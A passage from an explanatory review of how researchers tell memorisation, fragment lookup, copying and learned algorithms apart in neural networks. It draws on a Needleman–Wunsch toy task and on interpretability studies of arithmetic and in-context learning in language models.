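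Measuring the score directly takes roughly 1/σ² training runs per example, where σ is the acceptable standard error. For 50,000 pictures and σ = 0.1, that is about 5 million runs. Feldman and Zhang instead trained 4,000 networks, each on a random 70% of the data, so each picture was in the training data of about 2,800 networks and absent from that of about 1,200. Comparing the two groups gives a standard error of at most about 0.017.

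However, the score then describes a model trained on 70% of the data, which could change the result considerably for NW models near the dataset size at which they begin to generalise. Feldman and Zhang also tried retraining only the last layer. This was 720 times faster but found only 38 pictures with a score above 0.25, compared with 18,099 for the full method.

Near-duplicates can also hide memorisation. If a picture appears twice, leaving out one copy makes little difference, so both can have low scores even if the network has memorised them. Feldman and Zhang point out that CIFAR-100 contains many near-duplicates. In the NW task, a researcher would again have to leave out every input with the same pattern of matches. Scoring each cell separately would also help, because the model may have memorised only a few cells of a table.

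### Changing an earlier output

To test for copying, a researcher can change a score already in the table and see what the model writes next. A change in the next score isn't enough to show copying, because the NW rule also uses earlier scores. The researcher has to choose a change for which the rule and the shortcuts give different answers. The table for CA and AG offers one:

| | | A | G |
|---|---|---|---|
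| | 0 | −5 | −10 |
| **C** | −5 | −4 | −9 |
| **A** | −10 | 0 | −5 |

The last cell is −5 because the 0 to its left gives the highest option. Suppose that the researcher replaces this 0 with −9, which is the correct score in that position for CT and AG. The diagonal option is now −8 and both gap options are −14. The model's next score would then be:

- −8 if it follows the NW rule
- −14 if it copies the left neighbour and subtracts 5
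- −5 if it looks up the answer from the letters alone
- −9 if it repeats the altered token

A lookup from the neighbouring scores could also give −8, because these scores are now the same as for CT and AG. The researcher would have to try many such changes to find out whether the lookup is missing any entries.

Free generation tests the same thing whenever the model makes a mistake, because the model then has to continue from a wrong score. If the model always writes its most probable token, free generation and teacher forcing give identical outputs up to and including the first mistake. Exact-match accuracy is therefore the same under both methods, and the researcher has to look at the cells after the first mistake to find a difference.

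*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) classified errors of this kind in the steps written out by GPT models of the time. In a propagation error, a step follows correctly from an earlier mistake. In a restoration error, the value is correct but doesn't follow from the earlier steps, which Dziri and colleagues took as a sign of memorisation. In the altered table, −8 would correspond to a propagation error and −5 to a restoration error.

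Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Algebra*, altered the context to study copying. Their four-layer transformer read a list of facts such as "kc = f", in which the letters stand for elements of a group, a set with an operation that behaves like addition on a clock face. The letters' meanings changed between lists, so the model had to rely on the facts in each list. When a list had 200 facts, copying an earlier answer was enough to answer about 90% of the questions.

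In Todd and colleagues' model, one attention head did most of the copying. When they added the false fact "kc = j" to a list containing "kc = f", the head attended to both answers and raised the scores of both. When the list didn't contain "kc", the head copied the answer for "ck", although the two products differ in some groups. In more than 97% of cases, it raised the score of the token it attended to, even when that token was wrong.

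Todd and colleagues also tested questions for which the list contained neither the fact nor its reversed form. The model still answered almost all of them correctly when it had enough facts, so it could do more than copy. It seemed to combine several partial rules. Recognising the element that works like zero could solve about 29% of these questions, and eliminating impossible answers could solve another 39%. The model was only about 60% accurate on questions that required it to chain facts together.

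The copying head also helped with one of these rules by lowering the score of the zero-like element when that element appeared in a question. Disabling this head alone would therefore disrupt both copying and that rule.

### Does the new output follow the rule?

Chen and colleagues came closest to the test that the NW models need. In one of their tasks, a tag told the model which of two rules to use for the next number. One rule added the previous two numbers, and the other multiplied them by 2 and 3 before adding. The researchers replaced all the numbers with random ones and compared each prediction with what the rule gives for the two numbers before it. Four models trained on complete sequences agreed with the rule 100% of the time, so they were neither repeating earlier numbers nor recalling whole sequences.

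The models could still have been using a lookup table for pairs. There are only 127² = 16,129 pairs of numbers, and 300,000 training sequences would include nearly all of them under each rule. A lookup table is less plausible for the models that had to infer the rule without tags, because their held-out sequences contained pairs absent from training. In a similar test, these models saw six random numbers followed by two that obeyed one of the rules, and they continued that rule at least 98% of the time.

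The results were different when Chen and colleagues hid 10% of the numbers during training. Two of four models with tags agreed with the rule on only 64% and 80% of predictions, even though the test hid nothing. All the failures involved the addition rule.

A model can fail this test while using a correct formula. Under the addition rule, the ninth number is q₈ + q₇. Since q₈ = q₇ + q₆, it is also 2q₇ + q₆, which a model can use when q₈ is hidden. The two formulas agree on every sequence that follows the rule, but not on random numbers. Chen and colleagues found evidence of such alternative formulas in models trained on a single rule with hidden numbers. They gave the models random inputs and solved for the coefficients that best explained the outputs. In three examples, the recovered formulas matched between 90.0% and 98.8% of predictions.

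Some models tended to use an alternative formula even when nothing was hidden. If each number is the sum of the previous three, it also equals twice the previous number minus the one four places back. For the sequence 1, 2, 3, 6, both formulas give 11 as the next number. If we change the 1 to 50, the original rule still gives 11, but the alternative gives 12 − 50 = −38, which is 89 modulo 127.

The shortcut relies on the number four places back, so it can't predict the fourth number in a sequence, which is the first prediction the model has to make. Some models trained on two rules that each needed three earlier numbers reached about 95% accuracy overall even though they failed on this first prediction. In an experiment with a single rule, Chen and colleagues gave the first prediction 40 times its usual weight in the loss, and the model then learned the original rule instead of the shortcut.

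These tests show how a model responds to altered numbers. Because they did not feed the model's predictions back as input, they do not show how its errors would accumulate in free generation.

### Longer inputs and other shifts

We might expect a model that has learned a general rule to apply it to longer inputs. Dziri and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It was almost perfect on new problems of the sizes it had trained on, but its accuracy fell sharply on larger ones. They concluded that it was matching familiar patterns. Gray argues that failures on longer inputs may instead come from how transformers represent positions.

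The NW task shows how this could happen. With five-letter strings, a head can find the upper neighbour by going back six places. With six-letter strings, each row has one more cell, so the same head would fetch the cell to the right of the one it needs. The model could then apply the NW rule perfectly to the wrong scores. Longer strings also produce scores such as −30, which never occur in tables for five-letter strings. If each score has its own token, the model has never learned to use the token for −30.

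A fairer test would be to train the model on strings of three, four and six letters and hold out all strings of five. The model would then have seen every score and nearly every position in training. Success would be strong evidence against memorisation of whole examples or a lookup that needs all the letters. It would not rule out a complete table of local steps, which works for strings of any length and counts as a learned algorithm.

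A test can also change the distribution of inputs but keep their length the same. The Rule 90 models that So and colleagues trained on rows with unusually many ones also learned to handle ordinary rows, which shows that they did not depend on that balance of ones and zeros. But both kinds of row contain the same combinations of parents, so the test introduced no new fragments.

Todd and colleagues made a larger change by testing their model on groups absent from training. It was almost perfect on new groups with eight elements. It did worse on structures that obey fewer of the laws of groups, and failed on magmas, which need not obey any. In a magma, the known facts generally don't determine the missing one, so even an ideal learner would have to guess.

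Failure on an unfamiliar input is therefore informative only if the training data and the context determine the answer. For instance, if no training example compared A with T, an NW model would have no direct evidence that these letters count as different. It might still treat them as different, but failing to do so would not show that it relied on lookup.

The table below compares the accounts. "Experiment" means researchers have observed the result in some system, though not in a model trained on NW tables. "Prediction" means the result follows from the account but has not been tested directly.

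| Test | Whole-example memorisation | Fragment lookup | Copying | Learned algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New input made of familiar fragments | Fails (prediction) | Passes with enough evidence for each substitution (experiment) | Passes if the context contains the answer (experiment) | Passes (experiment) |
| Withheld XOR entry | Fails (prediction) | Fails if it relies on similar cases (experiment with non-transformer methods) | Fails unless the context contains the answer (prediction) | Passes if training determines the entry (experiment) |
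| Leave-out score | High, unless duplicates remain (experiment in image networks) | Low if other examples share the fragments (prediction) | Low (prediction) | Low (prediction) |
| Altered earlier output | Keeps the stored answer or fails to find it (prediction) | Keeps the old answer if the cue is unchanged (prediction) | Promotes the altered token (experiment) | Applies the rule to the altered token (experiment) |
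| Longer input | Fails (prediction) | Passes only where familiar fragments are enough (prediction) | Passes if the head still finds the right token (prediction) | Passes if it can handle the new positions and tokens (prediction) |

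## Do these distinctions hold up in large language models?

The tests on small models depend on knowing exactly what the training data contained. For most large language models only the developer knows this, and even an open dataset is hard to search thoroughly, so researchers can rarely guarantee that an input was held out. Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Illusion or Algorithm?*, point out that nobody can be certain that a test question doesn't appear among billions or trillions of tokens. They cite a report of contamination levels from 1% to 45% across widely used benchmarks.

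Large models also have plenty of room to memorise. There are 501,501 ways to add two whole numbers without going over 1,000, and storing every total would take about 5 million bits. Even at the lowest capacity estimate, that is less than a thousandth of what a model with 8 billion parameters can hold.

Longer numbers avoid this problem. There are about 8 × 10¹⁹ pairs of ten-digit numbers. If every token in a training set of 10 trillion were a different ten-digit sum, the set would still cover only one pair in 8 million. A model that adds random ten-digit numbers correctly can't be recalling whole examples, though it could still be looking up fragments.

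One answer may also mix several methods. A model that writes out its working can recall that 7 × 8 is 56, work out a carry and copy a number from an earlier line. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) note in *Close enough?* that commercial models often hand larger calculations to a software tool, in which case the answer doesn't come from the model's weights.

### Rough size and last digit

Arithmetic is the clearest case of a partial rule combined with lookup. In a March 2025 paper in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic researchers described how the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They broke the model's internal activity into features, which are patterns that respond to something recognisable, and traced how these features influenced one another.

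The model used two paths at once. On one, features for "near 36" and "near 60" led to a feature for a sum near 92. On the other, features for a number ending in 6 and one ending in 9 led to a feature for a sum ending in 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the right answer.

The rough path is a partial rule, since it gives the approximate size of the answer but not the exact number. The last-digit path is a lookup table with 100 entries, one for each pair of digits. It works for every pair of whole numbers, so for the last digit alone it counts as a learned algorithm. Combining the two paths gives the correct sum only if the rough estimate is within about 5 of it.

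The entry for 6 and 9 was also active outside addition problems, in a table of astronomical measurements and in a citation of volume 36 of a journal. In the citation, the model had to add 36 to 1959, the year before the journal began, to predict the publication year, 1995. When the researchers replaced this entry with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The cue is therefore a fragment that many different inputs share.

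When asked how it got 95, the model described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. A model's own explanation therefore appears to be poor evidence of how it calculates.

### A bag of heuristics

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examined four open models: Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. The prompts were short, such as "226 − 68 =", and each number was a single token. A few attention heads carried the numbers to the last position, and feed-forward layers in the second half of the model produced the answer there. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to account for most of the behaviour.

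Most of these neurons implemented heuristics, like those in the addition model of Du and colleagues. One responded when the result of a subtraction was between 150 and 180, and others when a number was even. The researchers could assign 91% of the important neurons to a recognisable heuristic. Switching off all the neurons for one heuristic lowered accuracy on the prompts where it applied by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%. Accuracy fell less on prompts where it did not apply.

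The prompts that Llama3-8B got wrong had slightly more relevant heuristic neurons on average than the prompts it got right, but those neurons gave the correct answer less support in total.

Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorisation. They found that in Pythia-6.9B these heuristics developed gradually and were already the main mechanism at the earliest stage when the model was good at arithmetic. They found no sign that the heuristics had replaced an earlier method, whereas in grokking a model switches from memorising to generalising.

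A set of heuristics could in principle amount to an algorithm. For example, "between 150 and 180" and "ends in 8" leave 158, 168 and 178, and one more range would pick out 158. If the heuristics always singled out the right answer, they would meet the definition of a learned algorithm used here, but in these models they sometimes fail to. The researchers also note that they defined the categories themselves, and that models which process numbers one digit at a time might work differently.

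### One mechanism for sums, months and hours

Kantamneni and Tegmark give a rival, more orderly account in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. They found that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a helix, and proposed that the models add by manipulating this helix, much like turning the hand of a clock.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found a mechanism of this type in Llama-3.1-8B, which is closely related to one of Nikankin's models. They asked it questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model turned August into 8, added 6 to get 14, and converted 14 to February. The addition relied on 28 neurons in a single layer, about 0.2% of the layer, and the model used the same neurons for ordinary sums, weekdays and hours.

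The neurons fall into groups, and each group computes the sum's remainder for a different divisor. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a plain-language account of the same research, shows this for 6 + 8. The sum leaves a remainder of 0 when divided by 2, and 4 when divided by 5 or 10. Larger divisors, up to 100, narrow the answer down further.

To test this, Feucht and colleagues moved the internal sum from a question about months into an ordinary addition prompt. In over 60% of cases, the model then wrote the expected number or that number plus 100. Adding 100 makes sense because numbers 100 apart, such as 14 and 114, leave the same remainder for every divisor the researchers identified.

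The months questions also show a partly learned rule. The model often got "twenty months after October" wrong. When the researchers moved the internal sum from questions the model had answered wrongly, the correct total (30 in this example) appeared in 63% of cases. The model had learned to add but did not always convert the total into the right month.

The two accounts may partly describe the same neurons. A neuron that responds to sums ending in 4 fits Nikankin's list of heuristics and could also belong to the group for division by 10. The accounts differ on whether the neurons form a coordinated system. Their reuse across four tasks suggests they do, but Feucht and colleagues had to amplify the signals tenfold to steer the model's answers, and Goodfire calls the account incomplete.

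### Where the sums go wrong

Carrying is the hard part of long addition, and models seem to have learned only part of it. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) proposes that a model writing a total from left to right looks only one column ahead for a carry. In 147 + 255, the first digit of the answer depends on the tens, which add up to 9. Without looking at the units, the model can't tell whether the answer begins with 3 or 4. (It is 402.)

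This partial rule leaves only a column total of 9 ambiguous when adding two numbers, but nine of the 37 possible totals when adding four. The paper therefore predicts that 97% of first digits will be right with two numbers and 88% with four, which is what we get if every total is equally likely and the model guesses the ambiguous ones right half the time. Random digits produce a total of 9 more often than that, so the first figure should be nearer 95%. The paper reports that the heuristic accounts well for the accuracy of the Mistral and Gemma models tested.

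Carries are also where claims about internal mechanisms are weakest. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) reviews earlier work on addition and finds no circuit in which researchers could change a digit and have the carry update correctly. Dalton then studied Olmo-3-7B, a model with a public training history, and found that linear probes could read the carries from its internal vectors. But when Dalton swapped the carry information between matched problems, the model gave the answer expected from the swapped carry in at most 12.5% of 64 cases with one method and in none with another. The carry may be spread across the model in a form these methods miss, or the model may not use what the probe reads, as in Darade and Thorat's small transformers.

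Multiplication errors show a similar split between size and exact digits. Bolton and colleagues asked five small models to calculate 16,991 products without tools. Qwen3.5-2B got 56.4% of them right, and its wrong answers were off by only 1.1% on average. When it got the tens digit wrong, the wrong digit had the same parity as the correct one 92.7% of the time, compared with about 44% expected by chance. These errors fit a model that tracks size and parity better than the exact digit, and would be strange if the model were retrieving unrelated stored products.

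However, the pattern doesn't hold in every model. The figure was 69.5% for Qwen3.5-0.8B, which was slightly more accurate overall, and at chance for Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-4-E2B. These two got fewer than 30% of the products right, so their errors may have been too close to guesses to show any structure.

The split between rough size and last digit also doesn't apply as clearly to harder problems. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), a survey, cites evidence that models find the first digit of an answer more easily than the last. Yet the last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, so a table of 100 entries would be enough to find it. Evidently, a model can have such a table for short sums and still not use one for every problem where it would help.

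### Patterns made from random tokens

Tests can avoid contamination by using random tokens. Niu and colleagues built such tests to study in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. They tested the Pythia models, which range from 14 million to 12 billion parameters and have public copies from many stages of training. They then repeated the tests on newer Llama models.

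Four of the six tasks need no outside knowledge:

- continuing a random sequence that appeared earlier in the prompt
- doing the same when different random tokens interrupt the sequence each time
- learning to pick out the word at a certain position in a list
- learning which label goes with a word hidden in a list

The other two involve stored knowledge. One is translating common words after a few examples, and the other is answering questions in which two countries have swapped capitals.

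Each task had 1,000 test examples. These are some of the results:

| Task | Pythia-410M | Pythia-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue a repeated sequence of 10 tokens | 99.3% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| The same, interrupted by 10 random tokens | 45.2% | 70.7% | 93.7% |
| Pick the first of four words | 61.9% | 77.8% | 87.8% |
| Pick the second | 12.8% | 22.4% | 40.0% |
| Pick the third | 23.3% | 29.7% | 33.8% |
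| Pick the last | 62.6% | 90.1% | 99.1% |

The models can't have seen these random sequences in training, so the near-perfect copying goes beyond memorisation. But a model with a general rule for picking the nth word should do equally well at every position. On the second and third words, Pythia-12B did about as well as random guessing among the four words.

Even simple copying depended on the tokens. Niu and colleagues roughly estimated how common a token is from its place in the model's vocabulary list, which common tokens usually enter first. Accuracy fell as tokens became rarer, with a correlation of −0.76 for Pythia-12B, and the gap between common and rare tokens persisted through training. This contradicts an influential 2022 claim that copying heads work regardless of the tokens. Niu and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is more than memorisation but less than an independent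 symbolic algorithm.

The result on rare tokens could also arise because their vectors have had little training and may be hard to tell from others. Even a general copying procedure would then fail, just as a Needleman–Wunsch (NW) model might apply the right rule to a score absent from its training data and still get the wrong answer. The uneven results across positions are stronger evidence against a general algorithm.

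### Altered questions

Another test changes the numbers in a familiar problem. GSM-Symbolic, for example, turns school word problems into templates and fills in new values. If a model has memorised the original answers, its accuracy should drop.

Success on newly generated problems rules out recall of whole examples but not copying. *The Readout Shortcut* (2026) studied how small models get from their written working to a final answer, and found that they mostly copy a number from a certain place in the text. With the steps of the working shuffled, a Qwen model retained 68% of its performance on the original problems and 73% on the newly generated ones, while a Llama model retained 83% and 81%. The new numbers made little difference. Shuffling should have done more damage if the models had needed to follow the steps in order.

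Models with 1 to 3 billion parameters chose a distractor number in nearly 90% of cases, while models with 7 or 8 billion did so in about 10% or fewer. Copying was still important in the larger models, but they were better at finding the right number to copy.

A drop in accuracy on altered problems is also ambiguous, because the new numbers may be harder. Bolton and colleagues found that accuracy fell as multiplications involved more carries. The altered problems should therefore match the originals in the number of digits and carries.

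### Guessing a text without having stored it

Researchers can also test directly for memorised text by giving the model the opening of a passage and checking whether it reproduces the rest exactly. If the passage is a benchmark question, an exact match suggests that the question was in the training data and that the model's score on that benchmark can't be trusted.

But some passages are easy to guess. In *Guess or Recall?*, Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025) studied passages from the Pythia models' training data that the models, given the first 32 tokens, could continue exactly for the next 32. One was code for a diagram that connected R23 to Y3, then R24 to Y4, then R25 to Y5. They report that it had only two copies in the training data, while a news passage with no such pattern had 783.

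One proposal is to separate guessed passages from recalled ones. A passage counts as guessed if it follows a repeating or counting pattern, or if its continuation shares about half its wording with the opening. To test this division, researchers trained image-recognition networks to sort passages using only maps of the model's attention. The networks scored 89.0% on the hardest class, compared with 64.7% for an earlier scheme with one more class. The improvement remained after the researchers adjusted for having fewer classes.

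Repetitive text produces diagonal lines in attention maps, so the networks may partly have been detecting repetition. Their success doesn't prove that the model never stored the guessed passages. Only a leave-out comparison like Feldman and Zhang's could show whether storage was necessary.

Ken Liu and colleagues reported in 2025 that models can complete text they were never trained on. Exact completion is therefore good evidence of memory only if the text is hard to predict from its opening.

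### Separating recall from reasoning inside the model

Tracing a full circuit is slow, so some researchers look for broader signs of recall and reasoning inside a model. Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, compared the vectors that four families of models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, produced for questions that needed reasoning, such as school mathematics, and for questions that needed a remembered fact. The difference between the two average vectors gave a direction that separated the two kinds of question across six datasets. Coding problems, which plausibly need both reasoning and recall, lay near the boundary. Hong and colleagues also report that strengthening this direction while a model answered improved its reasoning.

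GPT-4o, a larger model, scored how much reasoning each question in one dataset needed. These scores correlated with position along the direction at 0.84 for a Llama model and 0.75 for a Mistral model. Some correlation was inevitable, because the researchers had used the same scores to sort questions when they constructed the direction. The scores also describe the question and not how the tested model answered it, so a mathematics problem whose answer the model had memorised would still count as reasoning.

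Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, started from the weights instead. Curvature measures how sharply the loss rises when the weights move in a given direction. A direction used to store one passage may have high curvature for that passage and none for everything else. If its curvature is 100 for one example in 10,000 and zero for the rest, its average is 0.01, whereas a direction with a curvature of only 1 for every example has an average of 1. The weights used for memorised text should therefore look flat when curvature is averaged over much data.

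The researchers removed flat directions from three layers of OLMo-2 7B. Exact recitation of memorised training text fell from 99.9% to 3.4%, and recitation of famous quotations fell to 16.1%. Other abilities suffered to different degrees:

| Kind of task | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Facts from memory | 74–86% |
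| Mathematics with much arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

Removing weights linked to memorisation hurt arithmetic. In one word problem, the edited model wrote the same working as before but added 20 + 80 + 160 incorrectly, giving 220 instead of 260.

Merullo and colleagues leave open whether the model had memorised its arithmetic. Their method finds weights that few inputs use. The 28 addition neurons in Llama-3.1-8B perform a general calculation, but they might also look flat on average because most text involves no addition. A table of last digits would probably look flat too.

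The researchers also tested the method on an image transformer they had trained with random labels on 10% of its pictures, so they knew what it had memorised. After the edit, the share of those pictures given their random label fell from 81.6% to 3.5%, and the share given their true label rose from 10.5% to 66.5%. Accuracy on held-out pictures rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. The method can therefore separate memorised labels from a learned pattern, but it is uncertain whether it can separate a partial rule from its remainder, because the remainder may use some of the same weights as the rule.

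### Which tests carry over

Tests that change the input are the easiest to transfer, because they need no access to the training data. A researcher can give a model random ten-digit sums, or change a number in its written working and check whether the next line follows from the altered number. If the model's weights are open, the researcher can also block its access to particular steps. Dalton did this and found that carry-related steps influenced the rest of the text more after the later stages of training. Dalton also had each version of the model read the other versions' written working. All versions gave more correct answers when they read the final version's working, although probes could read the internal carries about equally well in the first and final versions. Much of the improvement therefore seems to lie in the written steps.

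Withholding one entry of a rule is much harder. A developer who wanted to remove every sum that needs a certain carry from the training data would have to find all of them, including those in tables, receipts and dates. Leave-out scores have the same problem and also require many training runs, which is impractical for the largest models. Any method that depends on the order of learning also requires more training, unless the developer saved copies of the model throughout the original run, as the makers of Pythia did.

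The random-suffix probe requires control over training, but fine-tuning an existing model may be enough. Researchers have already planted random strings in the training data of language models. Dentan and colleagues cite evidence that a model needs at least a few dozen repetitions to memorise such a string, which is consistent with experiments by Huang, Yang and Potts. A researcher could fine-tune an open model on NW tables with random suffixes, or with some of the tables shuffled among the inputs, and repeat the data often enough for the model to learn the random part.

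That experiment would answer a narrower question than the original one, because a pretrained model can already subtract 5 and compare two numbers, and its training data may have included the NW algorithm in textbooks and code. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) found that fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B sharpened the circular number representations it already had. A large model might therefore fit the tables long before the suffixes because fine-tuning drew on arithmetic the model had already learned. To find out how much it learned from the tables, the researcher could also fine-tune it on tables made with an unfamiliar scoring rule.
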